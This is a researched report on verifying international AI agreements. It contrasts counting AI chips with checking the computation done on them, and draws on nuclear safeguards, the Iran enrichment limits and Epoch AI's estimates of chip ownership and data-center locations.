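# Stock versus flow in AI verification: counting chips or verifying computations

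## Chips, computing rate and total computation

Verification, in arms control and in proposals for governing artificial intelligence, means checking whether the parties to an agreement keep to it. An agreement to limit powerful AI systems needs something outsiders can check, and most proposals choose computing power, or "compute". According to *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024), compute is suitable because large amounts of it are hard to hide and easy to quantify, its owner can keep others from using it, and very few companies can make the hardware. Data and algorithms, by contrast, are files that anyone who obtains them can copy.

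A verifier could count chips, which are a stock (a quantity that exists at one moment), or check the computations that the chips carry out over weeks and months, which are a flow. Counting is less intrusive, because records of ownership mostly show the size and location of data centers, while records of use contain a developer's models and methods. But the same chips can run both permitted and forbidden computations, and the count is the same either way. A verifier therefore needs to know when a count of chips is enough to establish what training has been done.

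### Chips, clusters, training and inference

An AI chip is a processor that performs very large numbers of simple arithmetic operations in parallel. The usual reference chip is the H100, made by the American company Nvidia and the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024. Operators mount the chips in servers, stack the servers in racks and connect the racks with a fast network to form a cluster. A data center is a building that houses one or more clusters. Meta trained its Llama 3.1 405B model on 16,384 H100s, and in July 2024 a Memphis cluster owned by the company xAI became the first to reach 100,000, according to *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission.

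The models are neural networks, which differ from one another mainly in a long list of numbers called weights or parameters. A training run is the computation that produces or changes those weights. The network processes an example, and the software measures the output's error and adjusts every weight slightly. Inference is running the finished model to produce outputs, such as answers to customers' questions. One answer takes very little computation compared with a training run, but a popular model gives so many answers that total inference generally takes several times as much computation as training did.

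### Why the size of a run is a number of operations

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as multiplying two numbers in the format that computers use for fractions. A chip's computing rate is measured in FLOP/s, the number of these operations per second, while the total computation in a training run is measured in FLOP.

The total follows from the design of the model, whatever hardware the developer uses. A language model reads text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. When one token passes forward through the network, each active parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition, or 2 FLOP. The backward pass, which works out how each parameter should change, costs about twice as much again. Training therefore takes about 6 FLOP per parameter per token, and Erben and colleagues give the rule as:

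C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is the total computation, N is the number of parameters active in each pass and D is the number of training tokens. Training a hypothetical model with 400 billion parameters on 13 trillion tokens would take 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.3 × 10^13), or about 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP.

Regulators like to use total training computation because developers can estimate it before a run begins, it tracks the cost of the run, and models have tended to grow more capable as it rises. Several laws use it to set thresholds. It is still a proxy for capability, and Erben and colleagues think it is becoming a weaker one. Better algorithms get more capability from the same computation, and some recent gains come from letting a finished model reason for longer, which adds nothing to the training total.

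### From chips to operations

The same total can also come from the hardware side:

total FLOP = number of chips × peak FLOP/s × utilization × seconds

Peak FLOP/s is the rate on the manufacturer's data sheet, and utilization is the share of that rate that a workload achieves. Utilization is always below 100% because a chip spends part of its time waiting for data from memory or for an earlier step of the calculation to finish. In language-model training, it is typically between 20% and 60%. The usual measure, model FLOP utilization, counts only the operations that the model needs. Developers sometimes discard intermediate results to save memory and recompute them later, and this measure excludes the recomputation.

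Suppose an operator has 10,000 H100s and runs them for 90 days at 40% utilization. Each has a peak of about 10^15 FLOP/s, and 90 days contain 7,776,000 seconds:

10,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP

That is just enough to train the hypothetical model above. For real training runs, however, Erben and colleagues report that hardware-based and parameter-based estimates can differ by up to a factor of two.

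The chip-hour, one chip running for one hour, is a convenient unit between the chip and the FLOP. The example uses 21.6 million chip-hours. Cloud companies often bill by the chip-hour. *From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute* (2026) describes a financial contract based on it, the compute futures that the exchange company CME Group and the data firm Silicon Data announced in May 2026. The contract's unit is one H100 running at 16-bit precision for an hour. In that time an H100 performs 3.6 × 10^18 FLOP at its peak rate, or about 1.4 × 10^18 at 40% utilization.

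A chip's peak rate depends on numerical precision. Chips can store numbers in longer or shorter formats, and halving the length roughly doubles the peak rate. The University of Tübingen's *H100* page lists 1,979 trillion operations per second at 16 bits and 3,958 trillion at 8 bits for the server version of the chip. Those figures assume sparsity, a shortcut that applies when half of the parameters are zero. Without sparsity, the rates are half as high. The 16-bit rate is then 989 trillion, which is the source of the round figure of 10^15.

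To add up chips of different makes, analysts convert them into H100-equivalents, each equal to the capacity of one H100. The research organization Epoch AI calculates the ratio from peak 8-bit rates without sparsity. Google's TPUv7 has about 2.3 times the H100's peak rate, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI notes in its *AI Chip Sales* database that a 16-bit comparison would usually give the same ratio, since most chips speed up in the same proportion when going from 16-bit to 8-bit. It also warns that actual performance can differ from the specifications.

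For the 10,000 chips in the example, precision and utilization together spread the possible total widely:

| Utilization over 90 days | Total at 16-bit precision | Total at 8-bit precision |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP | 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP |
| 40% | 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP | 6.2 × 10^25 FLOP |
| 60% | 4.7 × 10^25 FLOP | 9.3 × 10^25 FLOP |
| 100% (the ceiling) | 7.8 × 10^25 FLOP | 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP |

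Within the ordinary range of utilization, then, one and the same inventory is compatible with totals that differ by a factor of six.

### The ceiling, and what fits beneath it

The bottom row of the table shows the limit that a chip count establishes by itself. An operator with 10,000 H100s and no other chips cannot do more than 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days at 8-bit precision. A verifier who knows that the operator works in 16 bits can halve this limit, but that requires information about how the chips are used, which a chip count doesn't provide.

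The ceiling also rises every day. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) decline to say exactly how many chips make a cluster dangerous, partly because a somewhat smaller cluster can usually do the same work in somewhat more time. At 40% utilization and 16-bit precision, the 10,000 chips reach 10^26 FLOP after about 290 days. Training time does have some practical limits. Frontier training runs usually take two to four months, and Erben and colleagues report a common belief that they are unlikely ever to exceed a year.

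Training runs have an economic limit on their length because hardware and methods keep improving, so a run that starts later with better tools can overtake a very long one. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, puts the longest run worth starting at one divided by the combined yearly growth rate of hardware price-performance, algorithmic efficiency and spending. Under a treaty that slowed all three, with assumed growth of 6%, 50% and 3% a year, the limit is about two years. Parshall estimates that 10^27 FLOP within two years would take roughly 20,000 H100s. This estimate is generous to the evader because it requires the chips to run without a pause at nearly 80% of their 16-bit peak. At 40%, the same run needs about 40,000 chips.

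The operator can use the computation below the ceiling for any purpose. The 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP of the worked example could be one large training run, thirty runs of about 10^24 FLOP each, or inference. Each of the thirty runs would be too small to fall under a rule that starts at 10^25 FLOP. For inference, a forward pass takes 2 FLOP per parameter per token, so a model with 400 billion parameters could process about 39 trillion tokens for customers with the same number of operations, three times as many as it was trained on.

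Companies divide their chips among many such uses. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes tracking how a developer's compute is split between the stages of training, evaluation, experiments, inference for the company's own staff and research agents, and service to outside customers. The company probably keeps careful records of this split for planning and cost control. A chip count doesn't reveal it to an outsider, so Epoch AI keeps separate databases for compute use and ownership. Its *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) describes estimates of the compute that leading developers use, as distinct from the compute they own.

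Training and inference are also not always easy to tell apart. Some training methods have a model generate a great deal of text, or play many games against itself, and then learn from the results. Most of the operations in such a run can look like inference. An operator could also disguise a run's size by splitting one workload so that it appears in the records as several, as *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out.

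A cloud company can estimate a customer's computation better than an outside inspector can, because it knows which chips the customer had and for how long. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) calculates a customer's compute budget by multiplying the chips' peak rate by the time available and an assumed average utilization. Erben and colleagues note that this method gives only an upper bound on the size of any one training run.

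### Two meanings of "flow"

Writers on this subject often speak of tracking the "stocks and flows" of compute, usually meaning the movement of hardware. Sastry and colleagues discuss an international registry that would track "the flow and stock of new cutting-edge AI chips". Producers, sellers and resellers would report each transfer, and auditors could check the ledger for missing chips. Flow in this sense is measured in chips per month and accounts for the difference between one inventory and the next. The chips an owner held in January, plus those that arrived, minus those the owner sold or scrapped, should equal the chips held in February.

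Computation over time is a different quantity, measured in FLOP per month. A complete and accurate record of chip transfers would give an accurate inventory for every date, but it wouldn't show what any of the chips did between dates. The two quantities also require different tools, which *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists as separate mechanisms: a registry that tracks each numbered chip from the factory to its destruction, and a meter inside the chip that draws down an allowance as it computes. Similar registries already exist for cars, firearms and other things. According to an assessment the paper cites, the meter has no working prototype.

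From here on, "flow" alone means computation, and "flow of chips" means the movement of chips between owners. The nuclear comparison common in this literature needs the same care, because a chip is more like a centrifuge than like uranium, as Sastry and colleagues concede.

### Completeness and correctness

A verification system normally starts with a declaration. The operator, the party under inspection, states which chips it has and what it does with them. The verifier then tests the declaration for completeness, meaning that the operator has declared every relevant chip, and correctness, meaning that it uses the declared chips as stated.

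The terms come from the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities, and authors distinguish them in slightly different ways. The definitions here follow Parshall. Baker and colleagues use "completeness" more broadly, so that a secret training run on declared chips also counts as a gap. They divide verification into four checks, of which only the last concerns the stock of chips: that declared work took place as described, that it obeys the rules, that known data centers do no undeclared work, and that no hidden clusters exist.

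Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, divide verification by the route a violator might take. Keeping new chips from escaping monitoring and finding old ones that already have both concern completeness, while preventing misuse inside monitored sites concerns correctness. They judge that the search for hidden chips will fail first as the amount of compute needed for a violation falls, because small sites look like ordinary buildings. Baker and colleagues calculate that 100 high-end gaming cards match about 33 H100s, so a rule covering tens of AI chips would also have to cover anyone able to buy a roomful of gaming hardware.

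Baker and colleagues argue that an operator who wants to cheat will look for the check least likely to catch it, so a verification system is about as strong as its weakest part. For example, even a perfect census of chips offers little protection against a forbidden run on the counted chips.

Whether a chip census is enough to verify compliance depends on the rule. Koopmanschap and Barten note that an agreement can express its limit either as FLOP/s or as total FLOP. A cap on the computing capacity that a party may own limits a rate, and a complete inventory is enough to verify it, without checking how the chips are used. A cap on the size of a training run limits a total, and whether an inventory is enough then depends on how many chips the party has. An operator with 1,000 H100s would need more than two and a half years to reach 10^26 FLOP even at 8-bit precision and 60% utilization, which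 is longer than Parshall's limit for a run worth starting. The count is therefore enough if the verifier is sure that there are no other chips. An operator with 100,000 H100s could finish the same run in a month at 16-bit precision and 40% utilization, but its inventory entry would be identical if it spent that month serving customers instead.

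## Nuclear safeguards: counting uranium and counting centrifuges

Governments have verified limits on nuclear technology for more than fifty years, mostly by accounting for nuclear material. Almost every country without nuclear weapons has promised never to make them and must declare its uranium and plutonium to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check the accounts. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, argues that verification focuses on material largely because material that can explode is hard to obtain, while designing and assembling a bomb is relatively simple. Uranium and plutonium are also rare and emit radiation, which makes them unusually easy to track.

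Natural uranium is about 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Power reactors usually need 3% to 5%, and weapons about 90%. Enrichment plants raise the share by spinning uranium hexafluoride, a gas, in rows of centrifuges, which separate the slightly lighter uranium-235 from the rest. Safeguards therefore have to cover the centrifuges as well as the uranium.

### Closing a material balance

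The IAEA divides nuclear sites into accounting areas. At intervals the operator measures everything in an area, and inspectors check the result against the books:

material unaccounted for = (opening stock + receipts − shipments) − closing stock

Receipts include anything the plant produced, and shipments include measured waste. The sum in brackets is the book inventory, the amount that should be present. The closing stock is the amount the operator finds. The same calculation would apply between one chip inventory and the next.

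To judge how serious a shortfall is, the IAEA uses the significant quantity, which is roughly the amount of material from which someone might be able to make one nuclear explosive. The IAEA's safeguards glossary also estimates how long a country would need to turn each material into metal bomb parts, assuming that it has already built and tested the necessary factories:

| Material | Significant quantity | Time to make bomb parts |
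|---|---|---|
| Plutonium | 8 kg | 7–10 days from metal, 1–3 weeks from a pure compound |
| Highly enriched uranium (20% uranium-235 or more) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days from metal, 1–3 weeks from a pure compound |
| Low-enriched uranium (below 20%) | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months |
| Natural uranium | 10 tonnes | 3–12 months |

Suppose a plant processing plutonium powder begins the year with 200 kg, receives 120 kg and ships 110 kg. Its book inventory is 210 kg. If the operator then measures 207 kg, 3 kg are unaccounted for, which is less than half a significant quantity.

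Whether those 3 kg are suspicious depends on how well the plant can measure. Scales and chemical samples have errors, so the IAEA expects some difference at any plant that handles powders, liquids or gases. If the standard error of this balance is 2 kg, a gap of 3 kg is unremarkable. At a plant with four times as much material and the same relative accuracy, the standard error would be 8 kg, and someone could take enough plutonium for a bomb without causing a gap larger than that. The glossary lists hiding a diversion within measurement error as a concealment method, and an evader could also take the material in many small amounts over the year.

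Fuel assemblies are easier to account for because inspectors can count them as whole items. The material unaccounted for should then be exactly zero, and any other result calls for an investigation. Chips are also whole items, so a balance of chips can in principle be much more exact than a balance of plutonium powder. The IAEA expects tricks such as borrowing items from another site for the day of the inspection or replacing them with dummies, and these would work with chips too.

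Accounts of declared material can also balance while a plant makes something its operator has not declared. In the IAEA's example, the operator of an inspected reactor inserts undeclared uranium, waits while the reactor turns some of it into plutonium, and takes it out. That uranium was never in the accounts, so nothing is missing from them. A forbidden training run on declared chips is the same kind of violation. The IAEA has to check how a plant works and what it is doing, as well as what it holds, to detect such production.

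### Separative work and breakout time

How quickly a country could produce weapons material depends on its centrifuges and on what it feeds into them. Engineers measure a centrifuge's output in separative work units (SWU), which, as the Washington Institute, a think tank, explains, reflect both the amount of material and the level of enrichment. The standard formula is:

SWU = P × V(p) + T × V(t) − F × V(f), where V(x) = (2x − 1) × ln(x / (1 − x))

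P, T and F are the kilograms of product, waste and feed, and p, t and f are the shares of uranium-235 in each. One bomb requires about 27 kg of weapons-grade uranium. Producing that much from natural uranium takes about 5,000 SWU, according to the Washington Institute.

Breakout time is the time a country would need to produce that much if it stopped respecting its limits:

breakout time = SWU needed ÷ (number of centrifuges × SWU per centrifuge per year)

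In early 2015 Iran was running about 9,000 centrifuges of its oldest model, the IR-1, each delivering 0.75 to 1 SWU a year. The breakout time from natural uranium was therefore between 6.7 months (5,000 SWU ÷ 9,000 SWU a year) and 8.9 months. Brookings' *Iranian Breakout Timelines in a Comprehensive Deal* treats 1 SWU as a reasonable average because it matches eight years of Iranian operating history. Analysts learn a centrifuge's real output from records of use, as they do a chip's utilization.

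A stock of partly enriched uranium shortens the time because part of the enrichment is already done. The table below applies the formula to one bomb's worth of uranium enriched to 93%, with waste containing 0.35% uranium-235. The last column assumes 5,060 IR-1s, the number Iran later agreed to use, at 1 SWU a year each.

| Feed | Uranium needed | Separative work | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural, 0.7% | 6,900 kg | 5,100 SWU | 12 months |
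| Enriched to 3.67% | 750 kg | 1,900 SWU | 4.4 months |
| Enriched to 20% | 130 kg | 520 SWU | 5 weeks |
| Enriched to 60% | 42 kg | 140 SWU | 10 days |

Enriching uranium to 3.67% takes nearly two-thirds of the work needed to reach weapons grade, and enriching it to 60% takes about 97%. Real plants would take longer than the times in the table because they would need to rearrange their centrifuges for higher enrichment. The Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran’s Nuclear Program* warns that published estimates often assume the worst case and vary a good deal with their assumptions.

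Counting centrifuges can also be misleading because models differ in capacity. The Washington Institute's *Iranian Nuclear Breakout* rates the later IR-2m and IR-4 models at 3 to 5 SWU a year, so a thousand of them could do the work of 3,000 to 5,000 IR-1s. Analysts therefore have to convert between models, much as they convert AI chips into H100-equivalents.

### The limits in the 2015 Iran deal

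In July 2015 Iran, six world powers and the European Union agreed to limit both Iran's centrifuges and its uranium. Iran could keep 6,104 IR-1 centrifuges installed and use 5,060 of them, at its Natanz plant, to enrich uranium for the next ten years. The other 1,044 stayed at the underground Fordow site. According to the Bipartisan Policy Center, 348 of those were for research and for enriching other materials, and 696 had to stay idle. For fifteen years Iran could not enrich uranium above 3.67% or hold more than 300 kg of uranium hexafluoride at that level.

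Uranium makes up about 68% of the weight of uranium hexafluoride, so 300 kg of the gas contains about 203 kg of uranium and 7.4 kg of uranium-235. That is a tenth of a significant quantity of low-enriched uranium. To make a bomb, Iran would have had to enrich all of this stock further and make up the rest from natural uranium, which would have taken about 4,200 SWU in total. With 5,060 centrifuges, the work would take 10 months at 1 SWU a year per machine, or 13 months at 0.75. The Arms Control Association's *Appendix D*, a guide to such calculations, gives a breakout time of more than a year, which fits the lower rate.

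The limit on centrifuges would have achieved much less by itself. With 750 kg of uranium at 3.67%, the same machines could have finished in 4.4 months. A limit on uranium alone would also have been weak, because a country with enough centrifuges can enrich natural uranium quickly.

The deal let the IAEA check capacity and activity as well as stocks. Inspectors continuously monitored the equipment that makes rotor tubes and bellows, two essential centrifuge parts, and used instruments to measure the enrichment of gas inside a plant's pipes. The IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) puts the cost of monitoring the deal, including the broader inspection rights that came with it, at €10.4 million a year.

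### What the IAEA has known about Iran since 2021

The United States withdrew from the deal in 2018, and Iran gradually stopped observing it from May 2019. In February 2021 Iran stopped observing it entirely, and inspectors lost access to the workshops that make centrifuges. In June 2022 Iran removed all the monitoring equipment that the IAEA had installed under the deal. The IAEA says it lost track of how many centrifuges Iran had made as a result, and will never be able to recover that knowledge.

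Inspectors could still visit the declared enrichment plants, where Iran had installed more than 20,000 centrifuges by mid-2025, so they knew what those plants contained. But they could not rule out that Iran had more centrifuges elsewhere.

On 13 June 2025 Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites, and the United States joined on 22 June. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors, and Iran passed a law suspending cooperation. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) estimates that on 13 June Iran had 9,874.9 kg of enriched uranium, including 440.9 kg enriched to up to 60%, of which inspectors had verified 432.9 kg. To bring the total up to date, the IAEA relied partly on Iran's own figures and on how the plants had operated in the past, so its estimate of the stock depended on knowledge of the flow.

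At 42 kg per bomb, 440.9 kg is enough for ten. The IAEA and Western governments believe that most of this stock survived, according to Dawn's *UN nuclear watchdog report says Iran must allow inspections*. Some centrifuges probably survived too, according to Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*. The lack of information about centrifuges matters more when the feed is so highly enriched. A thousand IR-1s would need five years to make a bomb's worth from natural uranium, but only about seven weeks from the 60% stock.

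By June 2026 the IAEA could not state the size, composition or location of Iran's uranium stock, or how many centrifuges Iran had. In September 2025 Iran had signed an agreement in Cairo on resuming inspections, but it ended the agreement ten weeks later. Satellite images showed regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to a tunnel complex at Isfahan where Iran had stored its uranium enriched to 20% and 60%, but the IAEA could not check what was inside.

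The IAEA's next available findings, in a report of 13 November 2026, were little better. According to Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026), the Bushehr power plant is the only Iranian site that inspectors have visited since the strikes of June 2025, although IAEA guidelines call for monthly checks on highly enriched uranium. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that the IAEA also does not know exactly where Iran's newest enrichment plant is. Iran declared the plant, at Isfahan, on 12 June 2025, and inspectors were due there the next day, when the bombing began. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the United States, Britain, France and Germany again demanded access on 19 November.

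If Iran readmits inspectors, they can weigh and sample whatever uranium it shows them and compare the result with the June 2025 estimate. Some of the material may be under rubble, and Iran may have moved or enriched some of it, but inspectors would at least be able to see a shortfall. No similar measurement would reveal how many centrifuges Iran built while its workshops were unmonitored.

### Chips, centrifuges and models

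In this comparison, an AI chip corresponds to a centrifuge. Each has a rated speed, and the total work done is the number of machines multiplied by their speed and the time they run. The 290 days that 10,000 H100s would need to reach 10^26 FLOP is in effect a breakout time.

Centrifuges and chips differ in how easily a verifier can limit their inputs. Centrifuges need uranium, so the Iran deal could lengthen the breakout time by capping Iran's stock of enriched uranium at 300 kg. Training runs need data, which is too easy to copy for a verifier to impose a similar cap. An existing model resembles partly enriched uranium, since continuing to train it takes less computation than starting from nothing, but its weights are as easy to copy as data. An inventory of chips therefore doesn't show how much training a developer can skip by starting from an existing model.

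The products differ even more. Enriched uranium is a physical record of the work that made it. Suppose an operator has 5,060 IR-1s available for a year and declares that they only enrich natural uranium to 3.67%. At 1 SWU each, they could produce about 1,190 kg. If the operator can show only 700 kg, the product accounts for about 3,000 SWU. Either some 40% of the plant's capacity went unused, or the plant made something the operator has not shown. Inspectors can narrow this down by measuring the remaining feed and the waste, because all the uranium that entered the plant must still be somewhere.

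Inspectors cannot do this check on a trained model. At 16 bits per parameter, a model with 400 billion parameters takes up 800 gigabytes whether its developer trained it on 1 trillion tokens or 13 trillion, although the second run needs thirteen times as much computation. The developer can also send a copy of the weights to another country without creating a shortage. If the developer deletes the model, inspectors have nothing to find.

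Chips also do not normally keep a record of past computation. To fill this gap, Shavit proposed in 2023 that inspectors sample chips for traces of training. RAND, an American research organization, has suggested reconciling chip-hours with declared work. Both approaches require creating the evidence that a uranium plant leaves behind routinely.

### The dispute over the analogy

Sastry and colleagues devote an appendix to the analogy between compute and uranium. Their claim that compute is easy to quantify holds for the stock of declared chips. It is less convincing for the total computation in a training run, because a verifier has no stock left at the end to check the developer's reported figure against.

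Baker finds the record of nuclear verification encouraging. The strongest system for inspecting nuclear material has had no known major failure. The IAEA's earlier system, which concentrated on declared facilities, repeatedly missed undeclared ones, and Iraq came close to a nuclear weapon despite inspections. In response, governments strengthened the system, and in 1997 the IAEA adopted the Additional Protocol, a model agreement that gives inspectors more information and wider access. Inspectors also receive tips from national intelligence agencies, which have spies and satellites.

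This history is good evidence that inspectors can verify a national inventory if they have enough access, but weaker evidence that they can verify computation. Baker proposes equipping advanced chips with mechanisms that can verify compliance with rules about training, and using inspections to confirm that the mechanisms are present and intact, rather than relying on counting. Baker's rough estimate is that these inspections would cost at most about as much as those that countries already accept for nuclear material. The nuclear record supports the inspections but provides no evidence that the on-chip mechanisms will work, and Baker acknowledges that the mechanisms still need research and development.

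The bans on nuclear weapons tests, which Baker also covers, may be a closer precedent for checking an activity. About 300 stations around the world monitor for the acoustic waves and airborne particles from an explosion, and there have been no clear violations. But a nuclear explosion is hard to hide even from another continent, while a training run takes place inside a building over several months. From outside, that building may look much like one used to serve customers.

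*Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, takes the opposite view. It argues that AI has no input that governments can withhold the way they can withhold enriched uranium or plutonium. Smugglers have taken large numbers of advanced Nvidia chips to China despite export controls, and the few companies that dominate chip production may not keep their lead. Models are also software that companies have commercial reasons to distribute widely.

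Smuggling is a serious objection to any scheme that relies on a complete inventory, because a verifier cannot count chips that nobody has declared. Nuclear inspectors face the same problem with secret enrichment plants, even though uranium is scarce. But models, unlike uranium, can be copied. A verifier who discovers a forbidden training run after it has finished may be too late, because no inspection can establish that every copy of the weights is gone. Detecting the activity while it is under way therefore matters more for AI than for nuclear material.

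Neither objection rules out checking what declared chips do. The AI Frontiers commentary treats the nuclear regime largely as an export cartel, meant to keep materials away from countries that lack them. Countries that already own many chips could instead agree to keep their hardware and let one another check how they use it. The commentary's case against export cartels does not settle whether such checks would work.

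Its point about thresholds is harder to answer. A country either has a nuclear weapon or does not, and even an old, crude one changes the country's position in the world, whereas the value of AI rises gradually with performance. The 8 kg of plutonium in the IAEA's table corresponds to a definite event, making a first bomb, and physics keeps that figure fairly stable. An equivalent FLOP threshold would have to be based on a judgment about which capabilities are dangerous. Better algorithms would keep lowering it, making hidden clusters harder to find each time.

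## Epoch AI's count of the world's AI chips

Epoch AI produces the closest thing to a world inventory of AI chips, since no international agency accounts for them as the IAEA does for uranium. It uses public information to estimate how many chips the main makers have sold, which companies own them and where the largest data centers are. Nobody has to declare anything to Epoch AI, so its figures give an idea of what a verifier could learn without the operators' help.

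Koopmanschap and Barten used these figures in July 2026 to judge how much computing capacity a verifier might miss. They put the world total at 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of them to an owning company and had located data centers holding 15% of the total.

Koopmanschap and Barten refer to chips, but their unit is evidently the H100-equivalent, since Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) gives about the same total for the end of 2025, roughly 20 million, in that unit. An inspector would count physical chips, and that count can be very different from the number of H100-equivalents. Josh You's *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* reports that Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPU chips, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026, with the capacity of 2 million H100s. A gap of one million H100-equivalents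 could therefore be only 400,000 of these TPUs. The figure of 20.2 million is also well out of date, because that quarter's TPUs add capacity equal to about a tenth of the world total at the end of 2025.

### Tracing chips to their owners

Epoch AI first estimates chip sales, mostly from chip makers' revenue and typical prices. It is most confident in its figures for Nvidia, which has disclosed some shipment numbers, and least confident in those for Amazon's own chips. It says most of its 90% confidence intervals for sales span a factor of about two. The database covers Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei, but it leaves out smaller makers and does not subtract retired chips.

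Epoch AI then divides the chips among owners. Nvidia does not publish how much each customer spends, but it has said several times that its four or five largest customers account for about half of its data center revenue. According to its *Methodology* for chip ownership, Epoch AI takes each company's share from analysts' estimates and checks it against the company's reported capital spending. For 2025, it attributes 21% of Nvidia's data center revenue to Microsoft, about 13% to Meta, and about 9% each to Amazon and Google. It counts the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves as belonging to those companies.

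For some owners, electricity is a better guide to the number of chips than revenue. CoreWeave, a cloud company that specializes in AI, added 197,000 chips and 290 megawatts (MW) of capacity in 2024, or about 1,470 watts per chip including other equipment. Epoch AI uses such ratios to estimate chip counts from CoreWeave's later announcements about power. It then calculates that CoreWeave should have earned $4.93 billion by renting out the chips in 2025, close to the $5.1 billion the company reported.

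At the end of 2025, five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned more than 70% of the world's AI computing capacity, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Google had about 5 million H100-equivalents. Chinese companies together had just over 5% of the total, not counting smuggled chips.

Even careful counts can contain large errors. Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) records that until April 2026 the database did not properly subtract Oracle's Nvidia chips from those of "other" owners. This error added about one million H100-equivalents, or 5%, to the world total.

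### How much training the gap could hide

Subtracting the traced chips from the total leaves 4.5 million H100-equivalents. Of these, 1.12 million belong to Chinese customers whom Epoch AI does not identify individually, and 3.36 million to smaller known companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think that further work could trace many of them, leaving "on the order of a million" unaccounted for. That figure is a judgment, and they use it as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster.

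Smuggling could account for much of a gap that size. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers took between 300,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents of Nvidia chips into mainland China in 2024 and 2025. Every smuggled chip has to be diverted from the legitimate supply chain and then resold in China, so Epoch AI makes one estimate from evidence of diversion and another from evidence of resale. Most of the chips appear to have passed through server assemblers or small Asian cloud companies, which fall in the "other" category.

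In 90 days at 40% utilization and 16-bit precision, 10,000 H100s can do 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP, so a million could do about 3.1 × 10^27 FLOP. At 8-bit precision, these totals would double. Four of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would ban training runs above limits that range from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. A 90-day training run on the unexplained chips could exceed the highest of these limits about threefold.

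Known training runs use far fewer chips. A million H100s is 61 times the number Meta used to train Llama 3.1 405B. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) says a developer with this capacity could simultaneously carry out dozens of training runs on the scale of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. More recent runs are probably larger, but Epoch AI has limited data on the training of closed models since early 2025.

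An error equal to a small share of the world's chips can therefore amount to enough chips for a very large training run. The table assumes 90 days of training at 40% utilization and 16-bit precision.

| Size of run | H100-equivalents needed | Share of 20.2 million |
|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 3,200 | 0.016% |
| 10^26 FLOP | 32,000 | 0.16% |
| 10^27 FLOP | 320,000 | 1.6% |

A verifier relying only on chip counts would need a world inventory accurate to within about one part in 600 to rule out a hidden run of 10^26 FLOP. Large plutonium plants pose the same difficulty, because a small relative error can hide enough plutonium for a bomb. A treaty verifier could count much more accurately than Epoch AI, though, because it could demand sales records and count the chips one by one.

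It would also have to allow for chips that are not yet running. Epoch AI estimates that only 12 to 16 million of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 were in operation, since assembly and installation can take months. The 4 to 8 million in transit or awaiting installation far outnumber the unexplained million. An operator might find it easiest to divert chips before they are installed.

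### Locating the data centers

A verifier who knows who owns a chip may still not know where it is. To find large data centers, Epoch AI follows company announcements, local news and social media, then examines satellite images and building permits. Its *Methodology* for data centers describes three features that together distinguish an AI data center from a warehouse or factory: cooling equipment outside the building or on its roof, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation nearby.

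The cooling equipment also gives an idea of how many chips are inside, because nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat. Epoch AI counts the cooling units, measures their fans and estimates how much heat they can remove:

power for computing = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

Dividing a data center's power capacity by the power each chip needs, including its share of the server and network, gives the number of chips. Analysts usually have to guess the type of chip from what the owner was buying at the time. At a Google building in Omaha, Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers with two fans each and calculated a capacity of 210.5 MW, almost exactly the figure implied by a permit. It expects 80% of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Errors can be larger when analysts misidentify the equipment. At a Microsoft site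 in Wisconsin, Epoch AI first mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and got 1,500 MW, which is unrealistic for a building of that size.

The 15% that Koopmanschap and Barten cite seems to date from the launch of this database. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* reported that 13 American sites then held about 2.5 million of the roughly 15 million H100-equivalents delivered worldwide. Coverage has risen quickly since. Liang's *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (2026) gives 27% for July 2026, and Epoch AI's *AI data centers* gives 44% across 86 sites for September. The latest estimate, for 3 December 2026, is 46%, with a 90% confidence interval from 30% to 79%.

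Coverage tripled in little more than a year, even though the stock was growing fast. This suggests that the early figure reflected how much work Epoch AI had done more than how hard data centers are to find, though the remaining sites may be harder. Epoch AI acknowledges that it misses many data centers below 100 MW, and that together they could hold a significant amount of computing capacity.

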